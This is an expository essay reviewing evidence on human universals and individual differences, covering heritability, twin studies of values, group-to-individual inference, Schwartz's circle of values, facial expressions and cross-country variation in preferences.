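Selection should remove inherited variation, since better versions of genes spread and worse ones disappear. Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007), in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality*, asked why so much variation remains. For intelligence, they thought harmful mutations were the main reason. For personality, they favored balancing selection, in which different levels of a trait do best in different circumstances. For example, boldness might help a person thrive in one setting and get them killed in another.

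Mutation can keep variation going. If a fraction u of gene copies mutate into a harmful version each generation, and carrying that version reduces reproduction by a fraction c, a standard formula puts its frequency at about u/c. With one mutation per 100,000 copies and a 1 percent reduction in reproduction, about one copy in 1,000 is harmful. A mechanism that depends on 1,000 genes has 2,000 copies that can go wrong, so the average person would carry two harmful versions, and only about 14 percent of people would carry none. The mechanism can still be universal if each harmful version only makes it work a little worse, but most people would then have an imperfect copy of it.

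The evidence for the mutation theory is mixed. Using genetic data from more than 8,000 people, *Maintenance of genetic variation in human personality* estimated that common genetic variants with additive effects explained only 7.2 percent of the variation in personality on average. People whose ancestors were more closely related also had less socially desirable scores on three of the four traits. Both results fit the mutation theory, which predicts many rare harmful variants, some of which do more damage when a person inherits two copies. But Penke and Jokela (2016), in *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, thought balancing selection fit most personality traits better. They also moved away from the mutation theory for intelligence within the normal range.

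The dispute matters for the idea of a typical design. If mutations cause the variation, there may be a best setting, with most people differing from it slightly. If balancing selection causes it, no single setting is best, and being far from the average isn't a defect. Evolutionary psychologists used to treat personality differences mostly as noise, but according to *Specialised minds* that view is changing as evidence for adaptive differences accumulates.

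*Evolutionary Psychology and Normal Science* reports that defenders of a universal human nature accuse their critics of confusing deep traits with manifest ones. They are right that inherited differences in extraversion don't show that extraverts have a mechanism that introverts lack. But this reply defends a universal human nature only by making it less closely connected to anything we could observe in a particular person.

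### Does the mind come from a blueprint?

Buller disputes an earlier step, the claim that genes specify the finished machinery. He argues that genes direct the growth of a great many brain cells and connections, and that experience then determines which survive. Newborns, for example, prefer to look at any three high-contrast blobs arranged like two eyes and a mouth, but they don't prefer real faces to the blobs. Adults have a large brain region specialized for faces. On Buller's account, evolution produced the newborns' very simple bias and the brain's ability to specialize, and years of looking at faces then produced the region.

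The arithmetic would then apply to the genes behind the bias and the ability to specialize, and people would share the adult machinery only to the extent that they share the experiences that shape it. Nearly every baby sees faces, so adults may have very similar machinery for perceiving them. Tooby and Cosmides can accept much of this, because they count reliable features of the environment as part of what a child inherits. But there is less reason to expect people to share motives that depend on how others treat them as children, because children are treated so differently.

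In a 1992 chapter, Tooby and Cosmides also argued that minds should be as uniform as bodies, since any page of *Gray's Anatomy* describes people from all over the world in detail. Wilson replied that uniformity at a coarse scale doesn't imply uniformity at a finer one. Everyone's brain has two hemispheres, for example, but the small circuits within them may still differ from person to person. Buller adds that having two eyes and two hands is far older than our species, so it is poor evidence about mental adaptations that supposedly evolved during recent human history.

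### Human nature without universality

Some philosophers doubt that human nature should require universals. David Hull argued in "On Human Nature" (1986) that a species is a lineage and that an organism belongs to it by descent. On this view, a child born without a trait that everyone else has is still human because its parents are. Hull also thought that universality, when it occurs, is temporary. As Buller puts it, traits that are universal now may later belong to only a fraction of the species.

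Edouard Machery accepted that no trait is necessary for being human, but thought that human nature was still a useful idea. In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), he defined it as the traits that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs qualifies, although some people never walk. Nearly everyone believes that water is wet, but Machery excluded this belief because people learn it from experience.

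Hull and Machery disagree less than they seem to, since Hull was mainly rejecting the idea of an essence that makes someone human, while Machery was describing what most humans are like. Machery's definition would, oddly, exclude a temperament that a third of people inherit, even if selection kept it at that frequency. Buller would include it, because he thinks adaptive variation is part of human nature. On either view, if a trait is part of human nature, we can infer only how likely an individual is to have it.

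### Heritability

The heritability of a trait, which came to 54 percent for musical pleasure in the Swedish twins, can be written as

h² = V_G / V_P

where V_G is the variance associated with genetic differences and V_P is the total variance in the trait. Heritability describes a population at a particular time. If genetic differences and environmental differences each contribute 50 units of variance, heritability is 50/100, or 0.5. If the environment then becomes more equal and contributes only 10 units, heritability rises to 50/60, or about 0.83, without any change in anyone's genes. Nor does a heritability of 0.5 mean that half of one person's kindness comes from their genes.

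Traits that don't vary have almost no heritability. Genes direct the growth of fingers, but nearly everyone is born with ten, and most adults who have fewer lost them in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is close to zero. Tooby and Cosmides make the same point about legs. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, explains that consistent selection for a trait usually drives its heritability to zero, because selection uses up the genetic variation. A trait with low heritability may therefore be one that genes build in everyone, or one that has little to do with genetic differences, such as which language a person speaks.

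High heritability doesn't rule out a common mechanism either. If everyone has a mechanism that makes them aggressive when aggression is likely to work, strong people will be aggressive more often than weak people. Strength is partly heritable, so aggressiveness will be heritable too, even if the mechanism is identical in everyone. Tooby and Cosmides call this "reactive heritability". It is a good reason not to infer different mechanisms from a twin study, but the strong people would still be more aggressive, and a prediction that ignored this would be wrong.

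The biggest summary of twin research is *Meta-analysis of the heritability of human traits based on fifty years of twin studies* (Polderman, Benyamin and colleagues, 2015). It covers 17,804 traits from 2,748 publications and more than 14 million twin pairs, many of them counted in more than one study. The traits range from metabolism and mental illness to social values, and their average heritability was 0.49. For 69 percent of the traits, the results fit a simple model in which twins resemble each other only because of genes whose effects add up. The average doesn't mean that half of human nature varies, because researchers chose which traits to study and rarely run twin studies on traits that hardly vary, such as the number of legs.

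### Twin studies of values

A simple formula turns the two twin correlations into an estimate of heritability. Let r₁ be the correlation between identical twins and r₂ the correlation between fraternal twins. If both kinds of twins have equally similar environments, and parents don't choose each other for the trait, then

h² = 2(r₁ − r₂)

For instance, if identical twins correlate at 0.45 on how much they value tradition and fraternal twins at 0.25, the estimated heritability is 0.40. The home and other shared experiences account for 0.05 of the variation, and unshared experiences and measurement error account for the remaining 0.55.

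Twins raised apart provide another kind of evidence, because a shared home can't explain their similarities. In *Work Values*, Keller, Bouchard and colleagues (1992) asked 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs what they wanted from a job, such as autonomy, comfort or the chance to help others. On average, genetic differences were associated with about 40 percent of the variation in their answers. With so few pairs, the true figure could be a good deal higher or lower.

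Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016) studied how parents pass on their values by asking 399 pairs of twins aged 7 to 11, and the twins' parents, to rate their own priorities on eight core values. Parents and children resembled each other mainly because they shared genes, but the largest source of differences was factors that family members didn't share, including measurement error. These results cast some doubt on the common idea that children absorb their values from their parents' example, though children of that age may not rate their own values very reliably.

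Researchers have studied political values more. Hatemi and colleagues (2014) combined data on more than 12,000 twin pairs from nine studies conducted in five democracies over four decades. They found genetic influence on every measure of ideology except one, a question that used the words "Left–Right". Genetic differences typically account for an estimated 40 percent or so of the variation in political values. When they searched the genome for variants linked to ideology, none passed the usual test of significance, which suggests that any single variant has a tiny effect. Moral judgments also show inherited differences.

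Later work suggests that these percentages are rough. For the Big Five and other personality traits, Vukasović and Bratko (2015) pooled 134 studies and found an average heritability of 0.40, but twin studies gave 0.47 while family and adoption studies gave only 0.22. The 7.2 percent that geneticists traced to common variants is lower still. Part of the gap may come from rare variants, and part from genes that have an effect only in combination, since identical twins share every combination and parents and children don't. Some may also arise because people treat identical twins more alike, which would make twin estimates too high. Twin estimates for political views also have an error in the other direction, because spouses tend to agree about politics. If genes affect those views, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant variants, and the formula counts some of the resulting similarity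 as an effect of the home. Inherited differences in values are probably real and moderate in size, but a precise figure such as 40 percent deserves little weight.

None of this contradicts the main conclusion of Tooby and Cosmides. Their argument gives good reason to expect people to share a mechanism if it is complex, needs many particular genes and has no switch, but no reason to expect its settings to be the same in everyone. What a person values may depend largely on those settings. For example, two people may both feel sympathy for strangers in need and anger at cheats. If sympathy is stronger in one and anger in the other, they may disagree about giving money to a beggar who might be lying.

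Tooby and Cosmides expect inherited diversity to be greatest in traits that made the least difference to reproduction, and they observe that people differ more in their beliefs about gods or their taste in hats than in their desire to keep breathing. So we can be confident that a stranger wants to breathe and would rather avoid pain. But many of the values that people argue about seem closer to religion than to breathing, and the evolutionary argument is very little help in predicting which of those values a stranger holds.

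## When a pattern found in groups also holds within a person

Even when psychologists measure people one at a time, they usually combine the measurements before drawing a conclusion, so the conclusion may not hold for each person. Societies that score high on one trait may also score high on another, even if the two traits don't go together in individuals. Similarly, two traits can go together across people without rising and falling together over any one person's life. An experiment can also shift the average without shifting everyone in the same direction.

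### From societies to individuals

The ecological fallacy is inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among group averages. The sociologist W. S. Robinson gave the classic example in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using the 1930 US census. Among individuals, immigrants were slightly more likely than natives to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12). But across the 48 states, those with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), because immigrants tended to settle in states where more of the native-born could read. Someone who inferred from the state figures that immigrants were more literate than natives would be wrong.

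Psychologists met the same problem when they compared cultures. People in some societies tend to see themselves as independent, while people in others tend to see themselves as interdependent, or embedded in their relations with other people. People in independent societies also tend to think more analytically, focusing on single objects and their categories, while people in interdependent societies think more holistically and pay more attention to context. *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences* (Na et al., 2010) tested whether independence and analytic thinking also go together in individuals, using ten measures of social orientation and ten of cognitive style. The social measures distinguished groups as expected. But within groups, the correlations among the ten social measures were negligible, as were those among the ten cognitive measures. "Independent"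 may therefore describe a society well without describing a single trait that varies among its members.

Two traits can be strongly correlated across societies but almost unrelated among individuals. Suppose people in one society score half a standard deviation higher on average than people in another on two tests, and the tests are unrelated within each society. The two societies' averages are perfectly correlated, but if we pooled equal numbers of people from both, the correlation between the tests would be only about 0.06. Any correlation from Murdock and White's sample, where each society is a single row, may likewise not hold among individuals.

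### From differences between people to changes within one

People who type faster make fewer mistakes, because practice improves both speed and accuracy. But anyone who speeds up makes more mistakes. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, use this example, which they take from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Here are some made-up numbers for it:

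| Typist | Unhurried | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 30 words a minute, 8 errors | 40 words a minute, 10 errors |
| Intermediate | 50 words a minute, 5 errors | 60 words a minute, 7 errors |
| Expert | 70 words a minute, 2 errors | 80 words a minute, 4 errors |

Each typist makes two more errors when typing ten words a minute faster. But a researcher who tested each typist only once would find that the fastest made the fewest errors, and might wrongly advise the beginner to type faster to make fewer errors.

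A formula shows where the reversal comes from. Covariance measures how far two things vary together, and is negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. If we catch each person at a random moment, then

covariance across people = covariance of personal averages + average covariance within a person

For the typists, the sum is −40 + 5 = −35. The differences in skill outweigh the effect of hurrying, so the relation across people has the opposite sign from the relation within each typist.

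Ergodicity is the condition under which statistics computed across people equal those computed within one person over time. The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychologists could not assume it, in a paper that *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) calls a "manifesto". Ergodicity requires that the same process govern every person (homogeneity) and that its statistical properties stay constant over time (stationarity), so the average cannot have a trend, for example. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* illustrates this with a spreadsheet of 100 rows, one per person, and 100 columns, one per day. If the process is ergodic, the average of a column equals the average of a row. So if 20 percent of a population smoked, ergodicity would mean that everyone is a smoker for 20 percent of their life.

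Smoking doesn't work like that, and neither do values or personality. We call someone conscientious because they are usually more careful than other people, so their personal average differs from other people's. A trait on which people have lasting differences therefore fails the homogeneity requirement almost by definition.

But ergodicity can fail by a little or a lot, so Fisher and colleagues tried to measure the gap. They reanalyzed six data sets that had many measurements of each person. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with anxiety or depression, rated their moods and behavior four times a day for 30 days. Another used heart rate, and the largest used diaries from 535 Dutch volunteers. For each data set, the researchers computed statistics for each person over time and for each moment across people, using equal numbers of observations for both. The averages agreed to some degree, but the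 variance around them was two to four times larger for individuals than for groups, so a reader who knew only the group results would be too confident about any one person.

*Person, Population, Mechanism* summarizes findings on fear and avoidance from the same analysis. At every moment, people who felt more fear than others tended to avoid more. The correlation within each person varied much more. Some people showed no relation, and a few were more likely to approach a situation when they were afraid.

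The structure of personality can also differ between people. When Molenaar and a colleague ran a factor analysis on each person's repeated answers to a Big Five questionnaire, the number of factors varied from person to person. This supports part of Gordon Allport's complaint that factors found by comparing people need not describe anyone's mind. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* reports that in brain scans of more than 4,000 people, associations between brain activity and behavior often had one sign across people and the opposite sign within a person.

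In *Most Psychological Researchers Assume Their Samples Are Ergodic*, Speelman, Parker and colleagues reviewed a year of articles in three major journals. They concluded that most psychological researchers assume a pattern found in a group also holds for the individuals in it. *Statistics is not measurement* goes much further and claims that differences between individuals are "uninformative" about variation within them.

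A pattern found by comparing people can also hold within each person. Borsboom and Haslbeck point out that we learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing smokers with other people, not by following one person through spells of smoking. *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability* (Adolf and Fried, 2019), a reply to Fisher and colleagues, argues that researchers can often draw an inference across levels once they have accounted for the differences that get in the way. Voelkle et al. (2014), in *Towards a unified framework*, call this "conditional equivalence". Although the process in the typist example isn't ergodic, subtracting each typist's own average from their scores shows the same relation between speed and errors in all three. Typing five words a minute faster than usual goes with one more error than usual.

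The subtraction needs at least two measurements of each typist, which a single survey doesn't provide. Randomization also avoids the problem. If researchers tell a random half of a large group of typists to hurry, the two halves will have about the same mix of skill, and the hurried half will make more errors. This comparison correctly shows the average effect of hurrying, but not whether hurrying affects everyone in the same way.

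### From an average effect to an effect in everyone

A crowd at a fair once guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess matched the true weight of 1,197 pounds. Individual guesses ranged from below 1,000 pounds to above 1,400, and only one person guessed correctly, McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) write in *Psychology Is a Property of Persons, Not Averages or Distributions*. They think psychologists often make claims like "people judged the ox's weight perfectly". For example, reports that participants judged one act morally worse than another often use only averages and omit how many participants made that judgment.

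People with mood disorders have higher levels of the stress hormone cortisol on average. But *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* cites a study that followed 30 people individually and found that the relation between cortisol and mood varied greatly from person to person.

*Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data* argues that claims about how widespread a behavior is need evidence of how many people show it. Counting those people is difficult because individual scores are noisy. In the Stroop task, people name the ink color of a printed word, and they are slower when the word spells a different color. Suppose the true delay is 50 milliseconds for everyone, and chance shifts each person's measured delay with a standard deviation of 30 milliseconds. About one person in 20 will then appear to be faster on the mismatched words, even though everyone is actually slower on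 them.

The psychologists Julia Haaf and Jeffrey Rouder developed a better test and applied it to the Stroop task in *Some do and some don't?* (2019). Their hierarchical model treats each person's measured effect as a true effect plus noise, and the true effects as draws from a distribution across people. One version of the model allows true effects of either sign, while another requires every true effect to be positive. Haaf and Rouder then measure how much better one version predicts the data than the other.

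For these two versions the comparison has a simple form:

support for "everyone" = P(all effects positive, after seeing the data) / P(all effects positive, before seeing the data)

Both probabilities come from the version that allows effects of either sign. If the probability that all effects are positive rose from 1 percent before the data to 50 percent afterwards, the data would favor "everyone" over that version by 50 to 1. Noise is now less likely to mislead us, because the model accounts for people with small positive effects sometimes getting slightly negative scores.

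Haaf and Rouder found that everyone in their data sets showed the standard Stroop effect, although to different degrees. Under special conditions, they could get some people to show no effect. The truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more if they have heard it before, does not hold for everyone. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2021), in *The truth revisited*, applied the same kind of test to eight data sets with 1,105 people in total. Most people showed the usual effect, but in five of the eight data sets a minority reliably trusted repeated statements less. Repetition therefore increases belief on average, but using that average to predict how a particular person will respond might get the direction wrong.

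Even if every participant in a study shows an effect, some people outside the study may not. If 100 randomly chosen people all show it, up to about 3 percent of the population could still lack it without making that result surprising. The participants in most laboratory studies are also not a random sample of humanity. Still, finding the effect in every participant comes much closer to showing that it holds for all individuals than an average does, because testing each person could have revealed exceptions.

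### Schwartz's circle of values

Values have had more of this kind of scrutiny than most proposed universals. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed in 1992 that people everywhere recognize ten basic values, and that these form a circle. Neighboring values serve compatible goals, and values on opposite sides conflict. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, give the usual order as power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security, which brings us back to power. With equal spacing, the opposites are:

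| Value | Its goal | Opposite value | Its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Control over people and resources | Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |
| Achievement | Personal success | Benevolence | The welfare of people close to you |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Tradition | Respect for inherited customs |
| Stimulation | Novelty and excitement | Conformity | Not breaking rules or upsetting others |
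| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Security | Safety and stability |

The circle is a claim that people's values share a structure, but people can still weight those values differently. One person may put power first and another universalism, and countries differ in their average priorities too. The structure limits which combinations of weights we should expect, so someone who cares most about power shouldn't care nearly as much about universalism.

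Most of the evidence comes from questionnaires in more than 80 countries. Researchers correlate the ratings across people and use multidimensional scaling to place highly correlated values close together on a map. The map often looks like Schwartz's circle. But Schwartz explains the circle by conflict within each person, who has to choose between, for example, getting ahead and helping a friend. Correlations across people can't establish that, as the example of the typists shows. More than twenty years passed before anyone tested whether individuals fit the circle.

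Gollan and Witte (2014) tested whether the circular pattern of values holds within a person by comparing each person's ratings with ideal profiles. Collins, Lee and colleagues (2017) borrowed the method and explain it in *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children*. There are ten ideal profiles, one for each possible top value. In each profile, the top value scores 1 and every other value scores cos(36° × k), where k is its number of steps around the circle from the top value. If benevolence comes first, universalism and tradition score 0.81, self-direction and conformity 0.31, stimulation and security −0.31, hedonism and power −0.81, and achievement −1. A person's fit is the highest rank correlation between their ratings and any of the ten profiles.

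In Gollan and Witte's data from 17 European countries, the average fit was 0.61. Random ratings give an average of 0.49, because the method always picks the best of ten comparisons. Gollan and Witte counted anyone below 0.50 as poorly represented by the circle, which is a lenient cutoff because the average random profile almost reaches it. Collins and colleagues used the same cutoff for 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12, who chose among short animations instead of reading a questionnaire. About two-thirds of the children met the cutoff, from 53 percent of the five-year-olds to 80 percent of the twelve-year-olds. The circle describes individuals better than chance, but these studies don't show that it describes nearly everyone.

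Borg, Bardi and Schwartz used a different method, the unfolding model, and got a more favorable result. The model places every person and every value as points on a single map. The more important a person finds a value, the closer the two points should be. On a six-point scale, a rating of 6 becomes a distance of 0 and a rating of 2 becomes a distance of 4. A computer then moves all the points around to make the following sum, called stress, as small as possible:

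stress = Σ (distance implied by the rating − b × distance on the map)²

The sum covers every pair of a person and a value, and b only sets the scale of the map. The method doesn't assume a circle, so the value points could end up anywhere. If they form a circle in Schwartz's order, anyone near benevolence is also fairly near universalism and far from achievement. No point on that map fits someone who cares intensely about both benevolence and achievement and about little else.

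The researchers had five samples: 327 British psychology students, 69 other students in Britain, a representative sample of 2,261 British residents, 151 American adults and 75 students in Iran. The values formed a circle in all five, largely in the predicted order, and the model represented most individuals well. Other researchers have since applied unfolding to survey data from 1,523 people in Switzerland and 1,149 in the United Kingdom, and found the expected circle (*Value-related educational goals of primary school teachers*).

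The method is a reason for some caution. Before the analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average rating from their ratings, to correct for people who rate everything high or everything low. They then converted these scores into distances by subtracting them from a constant. Borg and Bardi explain that a very large constant makes all the distances look alike, which produces a circle of values with people bunched in the middle, and an apparently perfect fit, whatever the ratings were. When they reran the same five samples with uncorrected ratings, for which there is a natural constant, the circle appeared again, though the map now needed a third dimension to represent how highly people rated values in general. The order of the values around the circle is also better evidence than the round shape. But all the people in a sample share one map, so the analysis shows that a common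 circle fits most of them, not that each person's ratings produce a circle independently.

The most serious evidence against a universal circle comes from comparisons across people. Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012), in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, collected 318 tables of correlations among the ten values, from 65 countries and about 250,000 people. They grouped similar tables into eight clusters and tested each cluster with a stricter method than multidimensional scaling, which tends to produce a circle even when the evidence for one is weak. Three clusters fit the circle well, statistically and in the order of the values. By their figures, these three clusters included about half the people.

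The pattern clearly failed to hold in two clusters, which contained well over a third of the people. One consisted mostly of Eastern European samples, and the other was mixed but included seven of the eight samples from sub-Saharan Africa. In both, the values split into two groups. People who valued tradition and security tended to also value the welfare of others, while people who valued novelty and independence also valued power and success. In a third cluster, which had many student samples from English-speaking and Latin American countries, all ten values were positively correlated, probably because some people gave high ratings to everything.

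This matters for individuals because, as Borg and Bardi note, the unfolding model implies a circle in the correlations across people. If everyone in a population fit the circle, and the questionnaire measured their values well, the correlations should form a circle too. Where they don't, either the measurements are poor or many people don't fit. Poor measurement probably explains some of the failures, since the results depended partly on which questionnaire researchers used, and other Eastern European samples belonged to a cluster that came closer to the circle. But Borg, Bardi and Schwartz had no samples from Eastern Europe or sub-Saharan Africa, so their success elsewhere can't show whether individuals in those regions fit the circle.

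The position of a single value on the circle can also differ between populations. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* reports that the overall circle holds in China, but that being dependable, which Schwartz's theory groups with caring for others, lies on the other side, near achievement. A job may also reward values that are opposites on the circle. For example, *Mapping the Structure of Human Values through Conceptual Representations* (Coelho, Hanel and colleagues, 2018) suggests that a family doctor presumably needs both achievement and benevolence.

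Coelho and colleagues also asked people in Britain and Brazil to judge how similar the values were in meaning, without rating their importance, and the judgments produced roughly the same circle. Part of the pattern might therefore come from a shared understanding of the words. If two values mean nearly the same thing to you, you will probably rate them alike whether or not you have ever felt torn between them and their opposites. But meaning can't be the whole explanation, because an earlier study that Coelho and colleagues cite found only a modest correlation, −0.26, between how similar two values seemed and how far apart people rated them in importance. The circle also doesn't depend on Schwartz's choice of words. *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches* (2016) found a circle in an Estonian questionnaire with values taken from ordinary language.

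Everything so far concerns a person's ratings at one time. If two values conflict, one should also lose importance over time as the other gains it. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reports four longitudinal studies in which compatible values tended to change in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. But a study with a few measurements per person can't establish this pattern for each person.

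Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle (2021), in *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states*, came closer by asking people for a week at a time which values mattered in what they were doing. They compared the structures of general and momentary priorities, each between people and within them. All four structures matched the circle to some degree, with some deviations. Values are therefore a better case than typing, because the pattern across people holds at least roughly within them. Someone who knew your strongest value could guess your weakest better than chance.

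Some people may fit the circle badly because their priorities are still settling, rather than because their values have a permanently different structure. *Value incoherence precedes value change* followed 13 samples of children and adolescents and linked a poor fit to later changes in values. Careless answers could explain part of this link, since they would lower a child's fit and also vary from one year to the next.

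### Facial expressions

Brown's list of universals includes facial expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who visited the Fore of New Guinea in the late 1960s. Many of the Fore had had little contact with outsiders. Ekman and Friesen told each person a short story, such as one about a parent whose child had died, and asked which of a few photographed faces matched it. *Constants across cultures in the face and emotion* (1971) reported that most people picked the predicted face for most emotions.

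This is evidence that people recognize posed expressions, but it doesn't show how often they make those faces when they feel the emotion. For surprise, they rarely do. *Evidence for strong dissociation between emotion and facial displays* (Reisenzein, Bördgen and colleagues, 2006) reports eight experiments in which people were surprised. Most participants said they were surprised, and their behavior confirmed it, but only 4 to 25 percent showed any part of the expected expression, usually just raised eyebrows. Nobody showed the full display of raised brows, wide eyes and open mouth. Most participants still believed their faces had shown strong surprise.

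Other emotions show more on the face, but not reliably. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a large review by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, found that the facial movements that go with an emotion vary a great deal, both between people and within the same person. Adults scowl less than a third of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration or a stomach ache.

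Defenders of universal expressions reply that people hide their feelings, and that laboratories rarely provoke strong ones. The first point is true, and Brown's list of universals includes masking and modifying facial expressions. If this reply is right, the expressions are conditional universals, which appear when the emotion is strong enough and people don't hide it. But Reisenzein and colleagues varied both the intensity of the surprise and whether other people were involved, and neither made much difference.

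Good evidence also supports a regularity outside the laboratory. Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used machine learning to analyze six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions were more common in particular settings, such as weddings or sporting events, and about 70 percent of this pattern was the same across 12 world regions. This is a statistical regularity in every population, in Konner's sense. It doesn't conflict with the low rates in individuals, because an expression can be more common at weddings everywhere even though most guests aren't making it at any given moment.

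A pattern that holds both across a group and within a person can still be a poor guide to that person's feelings. Suppose people are angry 5 percent of the time, and scowl during 30 percent of their angry moments and 5 percent of the rest. Anger then makes a scowl six times as likely. But because people are rarely angry, only about a quarter of scowls would come from an angry person.

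## How much people differ within and between societies

Two neighbors can differ more in their patience or their religious devotion than two people from opposite sides of the world. To find out how typical this is, researchers split the variance in a trait into two parts. One part comes from differences between the averages of societies, and the other from differences among people within each society. The between-society share is the first part as a fraction of the whole:

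between-society share = variance of society averages / total variance

Suppose a trait has a total variance of 1 and 10 percent of it lies between societies. Society averages then have a variance of 0.1, and people within a society have a variance of 0.9. The expected squared difference between two randomly chosen people is twice the variance, so it is 1.8 if they come from the same society and 2.0 if they come from different ones. Knowing which society someone comes from reduces the typical error in your guess about them from 1 to √0.9, or about 0.95, an improvement of only 5 percent. If scores follow bell curves, a random compatriot will be closer to you than a random foreigner about 52 percent of the time.

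A low between-society share of the variation doesn't make a trait universal. That share would be zero if 99 percent of people in every society loved music, and also if exactly half did.

### Preferences and values

The most careful estimates of economic preferences come from Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. They surveyed representative samples from 76 countries, about 80,000 people in all. To measure patience, interviewers offered five hypothetical choices between a payment today and a larger one in a year, adjusting the later payment after each answer to find the amount that would just persuade the person to wait. They measured risk-taking with similar choices between a sure payment and a 50 percent chance of a bigger one. For altruism, people said how much of an unexpected 1,000 euros they would donate. Each of the three measures also included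 a self-rating.

Differences between countries accounted for 13.5 percent of the variation in patience, 12.3 percent in altruism, 9.0 percent in risk-taking and 8.2 percent in trust. For each trait, about four in five pairs of countries had significantly different averages. But with around 1,000 people per country, a gap of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation is statistically significant, and a gap that small is almost useless for predicting what one person is like.

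Even the biggest regional differences have many individual exceptions. People in the United States, Canada and Australia were the most patient on average, and South Americans the least. By a rough calculation from the reported averages, a randomly chosen South American would still be more patient than a randomly chosen person from those three countries about one time in four.

Other basic facts about a person don't help much to predict these traits either. Country, age, sex and self-rated skill at math together explained between 11 and 17 percent of the variance, depending on the trait. When Falk and colleagues replaced country with province or state, the range rose to 17 to 22 percent. So someone who used all of these facts to guess a stranger's traits would still make errors about 90 percent as large as those of someone who knew none of them.

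In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analyzed three sets of surveys that each measured values differently. The largest set covered 84,887 people in 62 countries. Fischer and Schwartz found more consensus than disagreement across countries, and they took this to refute strong claims that culture determines values. People nearly everywhere agreed that values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important. Only conformity seemed like a value that could distinguish one culture from another.

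### How much groups overlap

Another way to compare societies is to ask how much their distributions of scores overlap. If two groups have bell curves of the same width, and their averages are d standard deviations apart, then

overlap = 2Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large, but it still leaves an overlap of 69 percent.

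Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, applied this measure to 22 values and attitudes among 86,272 people in 60 countries. They grouped people by sex, age, education, income, religion and country, and found an average overlap of more than 90 percent. Overlap was lowest between countries, according to the researchers' summary for Science Trends. It was about 80 percent, according to the website ecnmy.

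An overlap of 80 percent and a between-society share of 10 percent describe nearly the same degree of similarity, although the first may sound like a much stronger claim of similarity. If 10 percent of the variance is between countries, two countries typically differ by about 0.47 of the standard deviation within a country, which gives an overlap of 81 percent.

The ecnmy article also mistakenly says that people of different nationalities were "in tune with each other" 80 percent of the time. Overlap measures how similar two distributions are, not how often two people agree. If half the people in each of two countries supported the death penalty, the overlap would be 100 percent, but two people picked at random, one from each country, would disagree half the time.

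Some pairs of countries are much less alike. Hanel and colleagues found that India and Libya overlapped by only 42 percent in trust in science, although average trust was above the midpoint of the scale in all 60 countries.

Small differences can also add up. Suppose two societies differ by 0.47 standard deviations on each of 50 traits, and the traits are unrelated within each society. From one trait, you could guess which society a person came from with about 59 percent accuracy. From all 50, you would be right about 95 percent of the time. It therefore makes sense to measure the overall distance between two cultures, and in 2020 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues proposed a way to do so, adapting a statistic that geneticists use for differences between populations. Even so, a person's society is still a poor guide to any one of their traits.

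### The ranking of values

Schwartz's ten basic values seem to have a typical order of importance. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations. On average, people rated benevolence highest, followed by self-direction and universalism (tied), security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. The average order was much the same in samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and college students from 54.

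To measure the agreement, Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's average ratings with the average of the other samples. The median correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. The main exceptions were in Africa. In every sample of Black Africans, conformity ranked highest and self-direction was unusually low, and students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern. The questionnaire worked poorly in some of these places, but the exceptions resembled one another too closely to be only noise.

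So the ranking is close to a near universal of societies. How many individuals have it is a separate question, because an average ranking may belong to nobody. Here is a made-up example with three people and three values:

| | Benevolence | Self-direction | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Ben | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| Chloe | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 5 | 3.7 | 3 |

The averages follow the usual order, with benevolence first and power last. But Ana and Chloe rate power above self-direction, and Ben puts self-direction first.

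Samples can correlate highly with each other even when the individuals in them differ a lot, because averaging removes most of what is peculiar to each person. If each person's ratings correlated at only 0.2 with the common ranking, and the rest of their priorities were unrelated to anyone else's, the average ratings of 200 people would still correlate with the common ranking at about 0.94. Most of Schwartz and Bardi's samples had between 180 and 300 people, so their results are compatible with individuals following the common ranking closely or barely following it.

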